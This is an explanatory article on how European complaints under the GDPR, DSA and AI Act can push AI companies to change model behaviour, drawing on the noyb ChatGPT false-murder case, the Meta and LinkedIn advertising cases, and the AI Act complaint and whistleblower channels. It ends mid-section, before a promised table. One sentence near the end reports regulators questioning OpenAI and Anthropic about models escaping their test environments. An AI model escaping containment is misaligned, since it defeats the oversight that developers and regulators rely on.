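# Using complaints to change how AI models behave in Europe

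## How a complaint reaches an AI company

In March 2025 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a Norwegian man. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, had falsely described him as the convicted murderer of two of his sons, while giving his home town and the number of his sons correctly. The group asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false story and "fine-tune" its model, meaning train it further, until its answers about him were accurate (noyb, 2025).

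A complaint here is a formal request that a public authority act on an alleged breach of law. In Europe, people and campaign groups mainly use three EU laws to complain about AI companies: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data; the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines; and the AI Act. The EU adopted the first two before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so anyone using them to complain about a chatbot has to fit its behaviour into categories that lawmakers wrote for databases and websites.

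### Complaint, lawsuit, investigation, incident report

The GDPR gives people two separate routes: they can complain to a data protection authority under Article 77 and sue the company in court under Article 79. Only a court can award compensation. Article 78 adds a right to sue the authority, and Article 80 allows a group such as noyb to act for an individual. *CHAPTER VIII*, on the website of Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces these articles. The two routes are easy to confuse. In the Law Society of Ireland's report on the Norwegian case, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), the headline refers to a lawsuit, but the text correctly describes a complaint.

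The man would have to prove less in a GDPR complaint than in a defamation suit. Smith (2025), in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, asked American lawyers about the case. One of them, JD Harriman, who practises in California, thought a defamation suit would be hard to win, though a Norwegian court would apply its own law. ChatGPT had shown the story only to the man himself, and a court might doubt that people take a chatbot's statements as fact, or that software can be negligent. The man would also have to show that the story had harmed him. A GDPR complaint requires none of this proof. Article 5(1)(d) requires a company to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct what is wrong, whether or not a third person has read it.

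In exchange, the complainant gives up control to the authority, which gathers the evidence, sets the pace and chooses the remedy. *Complaint about data breaches lodged with supervisory authorities*, published by Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, says the authority must investigate "to an appropriate extent" and tell the complainant about the progress and the result. The authority decides how much investigation is appropriate, though a court can overrule it.

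Authorities can also open investigations without a complaint, which may make little difference to the company. Under the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has the same powers whether it acts "on its own initiative or following a complaint". The difference is larger for people outside the company, because a GDPR complainant has a right to be told what happened to the case and can take the authority to court, while someone who hopes the authority will investigate on its own can only wait.

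Incident reports come from the company itself. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The company is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, and the people affected have no formal part in the report. Employees and others who work with a provider can bypass the company by using the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports,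 whereas people who complain to the AI Office have to give a name.

### Three laws and their enforcers

Since 2018, the GDPR has governed what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It applies to a chatbot because the company trained the model on data about people, or because the answers contain such data, so a complaint about dangerous medical advice that mentions nobody would have little basis under it. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. According to *I wish to lodge a complaint with a data protection authority (DPA)*, a guidance page from the European Data Protection Board, which includes all these authorities, people may complain where they live, where they work or where the alleged breach took place. Another country's authority may then take the lead. This happened with the Norwegian complaint, which went to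 Ireland's Data Protection Commission and which noyb still listed as pending after a year and eight months. An authority can order a company to change how it handles data, temporarily restrict that handling, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The DSA governs online services that carry or organise other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, which receives complaints from users. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated "very large" platforms or search engines, which the Commission supervises directly. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. No standalone AI service had come under its direct DSA supervision before, according to Brandstätter and Tar (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit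 designated under EU digital rulebook*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) lists among the extra duties assessing and reducing "systemic risks", which are dangers that the service as a whole poses to society. This duty does not specify which answers a chatbot must not give.

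The AI Act is the only one of the three written specifically for AI. It bans a handful of practices, sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems (which the EU has postponed), requires some transparency, and puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules, enforce it for most AI systems. Only the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The reason given in *Recital 162*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, is that this pools expertise in one place. Since July 2026 the Commission's AI Office has also been solely responsible, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own model and for systems inside very large platforms and search engines. This includes ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If another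 firm builds a recruitment assistant on OpenAI's model, a national authority is responsible for it.

These laws apply alongside one another. The AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR in force, so a single false or degrading output can breach both, and a complainant may have two or three authorities to choose from.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained part of an AI product, a very large set of numbers used to compute a likely continuation from some text or an image. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. An AI system is what people use, and it combines a model with an interface, the provider's standing instructions, filters, and tools such as web search. According to the European Commission's AI Act help pages, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) typically contains a general-purpose model and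 counts as a system because it has some form of interface.

A question typed into ChatGPT passes through several of these parts. The system puts OpenAI's instructions in front of the question, and it may also run a web search and add the results. The model computes an answer from all of this text, and a filter may then block the answer before it reaches the screen. A fault can arise at any of these steps, but the user sees only the result.

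The Norwegian case shows how hard it is to say where the fault lay. OpenAI later updated ChatGPT to search the web when somebody asks about a person, and the murder story stopped appearing. In its public statement on the case, *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model, and that nobody could be certain it was gone unless OpenAI retrained the whole model. It added that OpenAI had responded to an earlier complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, by saying that it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it. noyb is a party to this dispute and could not look inside the model. If ChatGPT calculates likely sequences of words, as noyb's own complaint says, the murder story may never have been a stored record that anyone could delete. But a correct search result also hides what the model would have written without it.

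This matters beyond ChatGPT because other companies build on the same models. These downstream providers access the models through a programming interface and add their own instructions, filters and tools. A filter that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT does not affect the recruitment assistant, which could go on inventing criminal records for job applicants. However, a change to the model itself can affect every product that uses the changed version.

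Complaints concentrate on AI systems rather than the models behind them, partly because users interact with a product and can save its output and send it to an authority. There is also a legal reason under the AI Act. The European Commission's form for the general public accepts complaints about AI systems but not about the duties of model providers, which only downstream providers may raise. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists those duties, which include technical documentation, copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, evaluating and reducing systemic risks. Even if the public form accepted complaints about these duties, a person defamed by a model would struggle to find one that the provider had breached.

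### Four questions about any outcome

A complaint can end in an order, a fine, a closed file, or a commitment, which is a promise that a company makes to an authority, often without any finding that it broke the law. Many of these outcomes leave the model as it was. A company can pay a fine over a badly worded privacy notice and change only the notice. To see whether a complaint has altered what a model does, it helps to put four questions to the result:

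1. Does it name a behaviour of the model? That means something the model outputs or does, as opposed to paperwork, staffing or the legal grounds for using data.
2. Can it be tested? Two people who do not work for the company should be able to try the product and reach the same verdict.
3. Does it bind the provider? The company must face legal consequences if it fails to comply.
4. Does it reach beyond the person who complained?

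A rule that passes on all four is a behavioural standard.

Suppose an authority orders a chatbot company to "be accurate". The order binds the company and covers everyone the chatbot might describe, but it names a quality that answers should have rather than specific things the chatbot must or must not do. A tester could not tell whether the company had obeyed, because the order does not specify which subjects it covers, which source to check answers against, or how many answers out of a thousand must be accurate. It also leaves unclear whether a chatbot would comply if it avoided false statements about living people by refusing every question about them.

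The GDPR's accuracy rule is general, but noyb's request in the Norwegian case applies it in a way anyone could test, by asking ChatGPT a few hundred times who the man is and counting the false answers. An order would bind OpenAI, but it would protect only him. The next person ChatGPT falsely linked to a crime would have to file a new complaint.

Now suppose the order reads "do not generate a nude image of a real person from a photograph". This order names an output, binds the company, and protects anyone whose picture somebody might upload. Testers could recruit adult volunteers, upload their photographs with several hundred differently worded requests, and count the nude images that come back. The order does not specify whether transparent clothing counts as nudity, or how many failures in ten thousand attempts are too many. It needs a failure limit because the same request can produce different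 results on different tries. An authority could add a definition of nudity and a maximum failure rate.

The harder problem is that the model is separate from the systems built on it. The company could obey the order by adding a filter to its own app, but the model could still make the images in any other product that lacks one. To stop that, the authority would have to word the order to cover the model, or pursue each downstream provider separately.

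The second order has a real counterpart in the AI Act, which on 2 December 2026 began to prohibit AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. The ban covers systems that providers intend for this purpose. It also covers any system whose design, training or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably. Including training brings the model into a rule that is formally about systems. A tester can check whether an outcome is reproducible, but the rule sets no figure for "adequate" or "reliably", and a photograph does not show whether the person consented. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse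 detection as examples of safeguards, but no threshold for judging whether they are adequate.

Breaking the EU ban on AI nudification tools carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The AI Office enforces the ban against companies that offer image generation on their own general-purpose models, while a national authority normally handles small undressing apps that run on somebody else's model. In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

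## What earlier complaints against platforms changed

The AI Act's ban on nudification tools has applied for only a few days, so it is too early to tell how complaints under it will fare. Campaign groups have already used the GDPR and the DSA against social networks and, in one case, a face-search company. The results range from LinkedIn withdrawing a feature within four months to fines that authorities have never managed to collect.

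### Meta and consent to advertising

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram, both Meta services, on behalf of an Austrian and a Belgian user. The dispute was about Meta's legal basis for showing people ads based on their behaviour. The GDPR lets a company use personal data only on one of six grounds, such as consent or the need to perform a contract. According to noyb's *Meta prohibited from use of personal data for advertising* (2023), Meta moved its consent clause into the terms and conditions at midnight that day. It then argued that personalised ads were part of the service it owed users by contract, so it did not need their consent.

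Ireland's Data Protection Commission led the cases because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. Its draft decisions accepted the contract argument. They proposed fines of at most €36 million for Facebook and €23 million for Instagram, for failing to tell users clearly what happened to their data. Authorities in ten countries objected, so the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which overruled the Irish regulator on 5 December 2022. According to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023), behavioural ads were not a core element of either service, so the contract could not justify them. In its final decisions of 31 December 2022, the Irish regulator fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and gave it three months to comply.

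By then four years and seven months had passed. noyb announced that Meta now had to get opt-in consent and that the fine had grown more than tenfold. The EDPB's account supports neither statement. The draft fines totalled at most €59 million, so the total rose less than sevenfold, and the order required Meta to have a lawful basis for its advertising but did not specify consent.

In a statement it updated through the year, Meta (2023) announced that from 5 April it would rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal ground for using personal data. This ground lets a company use data for its own purposes unless people's rights outweigh those purposes, and people have a right to object. Meta said the change did not affect how users "experience our products".

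The table lists Meta's successive versions. Its descriptions of the last three are based on BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026). BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, has itself complained about Meta.

| From | Legal basis | What users could do about personalised ads |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Contract | Limit some uses of their data in the ad settings |
| April 2023 | Legitimate interests | Opt out |
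| November 2023 | Consent | Agree, or pay a monthly subscription for no ads |
| November 2024 | Consent | Agree, pay, or choose "less personalised" ads with ad breaks, on a later screen that many people probably never reached |
| January 2026 | Consent | The same three options, without the screen that told people they were "all set" too early |

The complaints clearly caused the April 2023 change, since Meta wrote that it was switching to comply with the Irish decision. The move to consent is harder to attribute. In 2019 Germany's competition authority prohibited Meta from combining people's data from different sources without their consent. On 4 July 2023, in the litigation over that prohibition, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out legitimate interests as well, according to noyb's *Meta apparently switches to consent for behavioral ads*. Ten days later Norway's data protection authority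 banned Meta from using either ground for behavioural ads in Norway for three months. On 1 August Meta announced that it would ask for consent.

Meta said it made the change because the Irish regulator now read the GDPR differently after recent court rulings, and because the Digital Markets Act (DMA) was coming. The DMA is an EU law that requires the largest platforms to get consent before they use data from third parties for advertising. BEUC considers the DMA the main reason for the change.

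noyb's complaints still mattered at this stage. The EDPB had the Irish regulator extend Norway's ban to the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) in November 2023. One of its grounds, as the EDPB (2023) explained, was that Meta had not obeyed the orders of December 2022, and those orders existed only because of the complaints. The DMA would probably have forced Meta to ask for consent to use third-party data anyway. The complaints probably made consent come sooner and cover more data, but they did not achieve it alone.

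Asking users for consent did not end the dispute either. In November 2023, BEUC and 19 of its members complained to the network of national consumer authorities, arguing that it was unfair to make users choose between tracking and payment. Eight members also complained to data protection authorities in February 2024. In March 2026, BEUC was still asking both sets of authorities to finish their work.

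The European Commission, which enforces the DMA itself, got further. In April 2025 it found that the pay-or-consent choice breached the law, and Meta changed its screens in June 2025 and January 2026 under threat of recurring penalty payments. According to the Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the January version would give users an effective choice for the first time. BEUC disagrees because users must still go through an earlier screen to reach the less personalised option, which comes with interruptions that a lack of data does not explain. People the old design steered into full personalisation will probably find it selected by default.

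### LinkedIn's ad targeting

On 26 February 2024, four campaign groups, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Global Witness, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte and Bits of Freedom, complained to the Commission about LinkedIn (EDRi, *Civil society complaint raises concern that LinkedIn is violating DSA*, 2024). The complaint relied on a DSA rule that forbids online platforms to show people ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as their health, sexuality or political opinions. LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to, and a group's name can reveal that kind of information.

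EDRi's *Privacy win* describes how the complainants tested the ad targeting with a harmless advert, which they aimed at groups such as "Breast Cancer Survivors" and a network of Jewish professionals. They also switched on "Audience Expansion", an option that shows an advert to people whose attributes resemble those of the chosen audience. The Commission therefore received a demonstration on the live product along with the legal argument.

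A few weeks later the Commission sent LinkedIn a formal request for information about how it complied with the same rule. LinkedIn had withdrawn the option by late June, according to Bits of Freedom's *LinkedIn restricts ad targeting after our complaint* (2024).

The evidence that the complaint caused this change is much stronger than in Meta's case. LinkedIn had kept the feature despite the DSA's ban. Soon after the complaint, the Commission questioned LinkedIn about the same ban, and LinkedIn then removed the feature that the groups had tested. The claim that the complaint worked comes mainly from the complainants, and LinkedIn admitted no breach, saying it wanted to "prevent any misconception" about its ads. But Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, also credited the DSA with the change, according to Silicon UK's *LinkedIn Disables Ad Feature In Europe Over Targeting Concerns*.

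The outcome does well on the four questions in the previous section. Anyone with an advertising account can check whether the option has come back, and the change protects every user in the European Economic Area, wherever the advertiser is based. LinkedIn left the targeting option in place outside Europe. LinkedIn is bound by the DSA's general ban, but the Commission never ruled that targeting by group name broke it. A campaigner who finds another platform doing the same can therefore cite LinkedIn as a useful example, but not as a legal precedent.

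### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a US company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold police forces a tool for searching them. In May 2021 noyb, Privacy International and two other groups complained about the company to authorities in five European countries. During 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in their countries. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) compares a later fine on an AI company with that sum.

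The complaints against Clearview rank among the most successful under the GDPR by size of fine and speed of decision. But the company had no base in the EU, so authorities had no European subsidiary to collect from. In 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed the order. The rulings may still discourage European police forces from using the tool, but they did very little for the people in the photographs.

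OpenAI, Google and Meta all have large European operations, so a complaint against them has a better chance of succeeding. A small undressing app with no European office looks a lot more like Clearview.

### Why LinkedIn moved quickly

LinkedIn's advertising was also the subject of a GDPR complaint, first made to the French authority. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) took over the complaint as LinkedIn's lead authority and announced a €310 million fine in October 2024. By then LinkedIn had already stopped targeting ads by group for European users. The fine was still under appeal in April 2026.

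The two complaints about LinkedIn's advertising took very different courses, partly because of the laws involved. The DSA bans one specific practice, and the campaigners only had to show that LinkedIn was doing it. The GDPR inquiry examined whether LinkedIn's whole analysis of its members' behaviour was lawful and fair, which left far more to argue about. The DSA complaint also went straight to the Commission, so national authorities did not have to agree on a draft first.

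Money probably mattered as well. LinkedIn lost one way of targeting adverts but could keep selling them. noyb's complaints threatened the way Meta earned most of its European income, so Meta had a strong reason to fight for years over each legal basis in turn.

Yet Meta did drop the contract argument when the three months in the Irish order ran out, and it redesigned its consent screens when the Commission threatened recurring penalties. Paying a fine did not prompt either change, because Meta appealed against the €390 million fine and has not had to pay while the appeal is open. LinkedIn faced no deadline, but EDRi thinks it wanted to avoid a full investigation, which could have ended in a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. Both companies changed course when an authority was ready to take a credible next step and they knew what they had to stop doing. Anyone drafting a complaint should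 therefore spend more effort on the order they want, and the date it should take effect, than on arguing for a large fine.

### How many complaints succeed, and how long they take

These cases are famous partly because they produced results. In late October 2026 noyb's website listed 890 cases, of which 408, or 46%, were still pending. The other 482 are not all victories, because a case can also close with a rejection or a settlement. noyb employs specialist lawyers and chooses its cases, so a person who complains alone is probably less likely to succeed.

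Some successful complaints take years. In October 2026, Norway's authority fined Xandr, a Microsoft advertising company, €8.5 million for its handling of data from the dating app Grindr, following a complaint noyb made in 2020. The investigation of part of the 2018 complaint against Meta has barely started. The EDPB told the Irish regulator in 2022 to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data, but the regulator went to court instead. In January 2025, more than six and a half years after the complaint, the EU's General Court ruled that the regulator had to investigate, noyb reported.

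Fines are rare. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, reports that 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. That figure includes cases that no complaint started, so it is only a rough guide to a complainant's chances. Ireland's regulator concluded 11,734 cases in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the regulator's own register lists four fines for that year. One was the €530 million fine on TikTok for giving staff in China access to Europeans' data. The other three, on Irish public bodies, totalled less than €1 million.

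Few complaints lead to fines, but many still get the complainant a result. McCann FitzGerald, a Dublin law firm, reports that the Irish regulator concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025 and that 163 of them, or 78%, ended in an amicable resolution. In such a settlement, the company typically gives the person what they asked for, such as a copy of their data or its deletion. This can resolve a personal grievance, but it does little for someone who wants the company to change how it treats everyone, because the company can settle with one person without changing its practices.

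Complainants who want to change a platform's general practices now have better law to rely on, at least in Ireland. In May 2026 the Irish High Court rejected Meta's challenge to an inquiry that had begun with a single complaint about personal data. The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026) reports that the regulator can use such an inquiry to make orders about Meta's general data access practices and to impose a fine of up to €430 million. Meta had argued against both.

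noyb itself is changing tactics. It filed only 21 new GDPR complaints in 2025, and in noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!* (2026) it describes collective redress, in which a group sues on behalf of many people at once, as its main new approach to enforcement. This is a telling choice by the group with the most experience of the complaint route, although noyb also spent much of that year lobbying over changes to the GDPR.

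### What happens to large fines in court

Companies appeal nearly every large fine. In Ireland this stops collection, because a fine becomes payable only once a court has confirmed it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a register last updated in April 2026, lists 12 fines of more than €1 million. Eleven were under appeal, and the regulator had collected the other, a €17 million fine on Meta from 2022. It had collected 20 of the 23 smaller fines, mostly from Irish public bodies and companies. In all, it had collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion imposed, or roughly 0.5%.

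Ireland's figures matter a lot because its regulator has issued eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. PPC Land, citing another firm's data, reports that courts have annulled or are still considering nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines across Europe. That share seems too low, since the Irish appeals alone cover €4.02 billion, more than half of the total.

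The Irish regulator told reporters that none of the fines were uncollectable, but that many depended on a case about WhatsApp, another Meta service (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026). The regulator had fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, after the EDPB pushed the amount up. In February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that WhatsApp could challenge the EDPB's decision directly and sent the case back to a lower court, which now has to decide whether WhatsApp broke the law. Healy and Hunt (2026), in *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*, expect the ruling to let Meta's other challenges proceed, including those against the EDPB decisions behind the €390 million fine and the 2023 advertising ban. The legal findings that pushed Meta towards consent could still be overturned, eight years after noyb complained.

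Too few appeals have finished to show reliably how often courts uphold regulators' decisions, but early results suggest that findings of illegality hold up better than the fines. In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the findings against TikTok and the regulator's power to fine it, but left the amount for a later judgment.

In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising without proper consent. An appeal court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the authority had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault, for instance through negligence, or whether the sum was proportionate. The court largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the GDPR, and the authority can now reassess the case and decide whether to impose a new fine. In the same week a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI because it held that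 the case belonged to Ireland.

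## Choosing the law and the authority

A complaint can fail because the complainant chose a law that does not cover the fault, or that gives them no right to complain about it. The authority can then close the file without looking at what the company did, well before a court considers which country's authority should have handled the complaint.

The same company could run a chatbot that falsely describes a named woman as a convicted thief, offer an image tool that turns a photograph of her into a nude picture, and release one of the most advanced general-purpose models without the safety evaluation that the AI Act requires. The people who may complain, and the authority they may complain to, are different for each fault.

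### The GDPR: affected people and groups they authorise

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, "data subjects", the people whose personal data an organisation has used, have the right to complain. The woman can complain about the false conviction and the nude picture, because her name and face are personal data. A user who came across the false story cannot complain in his own right, and neither can her employer.

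Her complaint should name the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which the GDPR calls the controller. OpenAI is the controller for ChatGPT. If the false story appeared in a recruitment assistant that another firm built on OpenAI's model, the controller might be that firm or the employer using the tool, and she may not be able to tell which. She can name every company she can identify, and the authority handles the complaint free of charge.

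Campaign groups rely on Article 80, which lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, as the Norwegian man did with noyb. The organisation must have public-interest aims in its statutes and be active in data protection. Article 80 also lets each EU country decide whether such groups may complain without anyone's authorisation. Where national law does not allow this, a group that finds a chatbot inventing crimes about many people still needs one of them to authorise the complaint.

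That person may be hardest to find where the harm is worst. A woman whose nude picture is circulating may not want to give her name to the company that made it, but the company usually has to know who she is to find and delete her data.

The data protection authority owes a complainant more than any other authority she can choose. It must keep her informed, and she can take it to court if she hears nothing for three months. However, the GDPR does not cover a company's failure to run a safety evaluation, because that failure does not in itself involve anyone's personal data.

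### The DSA: users of platforms and search engines

Article 53 of the DSA lets users of an online service, and organisations they authorise, file complaints. Users do not have to show that the service harmed them personally, so the DSA is better suited than the GDPR to complaints about how a service treats everyone. But the complaint must allege that an online intermediary, such as a social network, web host or search engine, breached the DSA. An image tool built into a social network can qualify, but an undressing app that runs on its own website and shows each picture only to the person who requested it probably does not. The DSA covers ChatGPT at least as a search engine, because the Commission designated it as one.

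Users complain to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country they are in. Germany's coordinator, which is part of the federal network regulator, recorded 2,033 complaints under Article 53 in 2025 (*Activity report 2025*, 2026). It sent 255 of them to coordinators in other countries, including 237 to Ireland, where many large platforms have their EU base. Each forwarded complaint had to be translated into English, and staff entered it by hand in the authorities' shared system. The coordinator also emailed one complaint to the Commission. Because so few complaints went abroad, the coordinator probably either filters them heavily or had not yet dealt with many of them.

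The coordinator has to assess a complaint, forward it where appropriate, and keep the complainant informed as national law provides. It does not get pictures taken down, and the German complaint form tells users to report illegal content to the platform, so the woman should report the nude picture there first. If the platform has no working way to report it, or ignores her report, she can complain to the coordinator about a DSA breach.

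The four groups that complained about LinkedIn bypassed this route and wrote directly to the Commission. They succeeded, although Article 53 did not entitle them to anything from the Commission.

### The AI Act's public complaints tool

Article 85 of the AI Act has the broadest rule on who can complain. Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act may do so, whether or not the breach affected them. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guidance page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms that public interest organisations can use the Commission's complaints tool. A campaign group that has tested an image tool on consenting volunteers can therefore file in its own name, without finding a victim to sign the complaint.

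The tool is a web form run by the AI Office. It covers only the AI systems for which the Office is solely responsible, such as ChatGPT. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this responsibility. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities, each with its own procedure.

Complainants can write in any official EU language. They must give their name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged breach, and they can attach documents. They then get a reference number to quote in later messages. The European Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially and to tell people if theirs falls outside the AI Office's remit. The Office may pass a complaint to a national authority, but only if the complainant agreed beforehand.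 This consent is worth giving for anyone unsure who built the model behind a product, because a misdirected complaint may otherwise go no further.

Under the European Union's July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office can use its powers as a market surveillance authority after a complaint, such as demanding documents, even before it opens an investigation. If it opens one, it has to notify the company, which can see the file, respond to preliminary findings and offer commitments. The person who complained has none of these rights.

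If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach by a system under the AI Office's control, it can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. No such deadline applies to complaints from members of the public. A complainant with strong evidence could therefore also send that evidence to the national market surveillance authority and ask the authority to make the request, though it does not have to agree.

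### How the tool is narrower than Article 85

RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, a page on a legal reference site, reproduces Article 85, which lets people complain to the relevant market surveillance authority about infringements of the Regulation. Authorities must take complaints into account and handle them under their own procedures, but the article does not guarantee an investigation or a decision.

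The tool covers only certain systems, which fits this wording because national authorities are responsible for the others. But PPC Land noticed that the Commission's page for the tool leaves out some of the law's exceptions. It doesn't mention that certain systems supplied by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions stay with national authorities even if the supplier also built the model.

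The tool's more serious limit is that it excludes model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Article 85 makes no exception for these articles, which are plainly provisions of the Act. Because only the Commission enforces them, the exclusion leaves the public with no authority to complain to.

The Commission can defend the limit by pointing to the words "market surveillance authority" in Article 85. The amended Act gives the AI Office that role when it supervises AI systems, while the Commission's power over models has a separate basis in Article 88. Article 89(2) also gives downstream providers a right to complain about model providers, which would add little if everyone already had it. The Commission's reading is probably the better one. The EU left Article 85 unchanged when it rewrote much of the Act's enforcement chapter in July 2026, so a campaign group that wants to complain about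 model duties would have to persuade a court to reject that reading or the legislature to change the Act.

### Complaints by downstream providers

According to the European Commission's page on complaints under Article 89(2), published on 31 July 2026, a downstream provider fills in a template, signs it and emails it to the AI Office. The company must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. Article 89(2), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the complaint to include the model provider's point of contact, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for thinking the provider broke them.

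Article 89(2) covers "an infringement of this Regulation", but the Commission accepts only complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The difference may matter little in practice, because those articles contain most of a model provider's obligations to its customers. The Commission gives the company a reference number and tells it if the complaint is ineligible, but neither Article 89 nor the Commission's page sets a deadline for a decision.

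A company that complains through this channel is usually accusing a supplier it depends on. PPC Land, citing the channel's privacy statement, reports that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it and that the accused company can read it to defend itself. A start-up whose only product runs on one company's model would have to weigh that against the problem of a missing document. PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies use the channel, which seems likely.

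The channel also suits some breaches much better than others. A downstream provider knows when it has not received the technical information it should have, but it cannot directly tell that a safety evaluation never took place. It would have to infer this from what the model provider has published, or from gaps in the answers to its questions.

A campaign group could try to become a downstream provider itself. The Act's definition of a provider includes organisations that offer an AI system under their own name free of charge, so a group might qualify by building a simple public chatbot on the model. The Commission could object that the chatbot existed only to create a right to complain. Nobody appears to have tested the idea, and working with an established company that already uses the model would be safer.

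### Insiders and the scientific panel

Employees can report problems that outsiders cannot see, and the AI Act Whistleblower Tool gives them a way to do so. The Commission opened it on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025), though it is often presented as new alongside the two complaint channels. The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a model provider, or to a provider of systems under the AI Office's control. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, also includes suppliers.

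Reports can concern the duties on model providers, so an engineer who knows that the company skipped an evaluation can tell the AI Office. The Office can ask follow-up questions through the tool's secure inbox without learning who the person is. It has committed to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines are clearer than those for a member of the public who complains with a name and address.

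EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation since 2 August 2026. This may be little help to staff in the United States, where the largest model companies are based. AIWI says American insiders may qualify for protection under US securities rules, and advises anyone thinking of reporting to talk to a lawyer first.

The AI Act also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 90* explains that the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning, when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for being classed as a systemic-risk model. The Commission may then use its investigative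 powers, but does not have to. Members of the public have no right to ask for an alert, though a campaign group can send its test results to panel members and hope they act on them.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members have already contributed to the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, about incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The Commission did not describe this as a response to a qualified alert or a public complaint.

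No complaint through the public tool or the downstream channel, and no report through the whistleblower tool, appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how many people have used them, because the AI Office handles complaints confidentially and the amended Act requires it to publish decisions only once it has opened formal proceedings against a company. It could reject hundreds of complaints without publishing anything about them.

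### Where each fault can go

The table shows which channels are open for the three faults. The whistleblower tool is in the last row because a report made through it is not a formal complaint.

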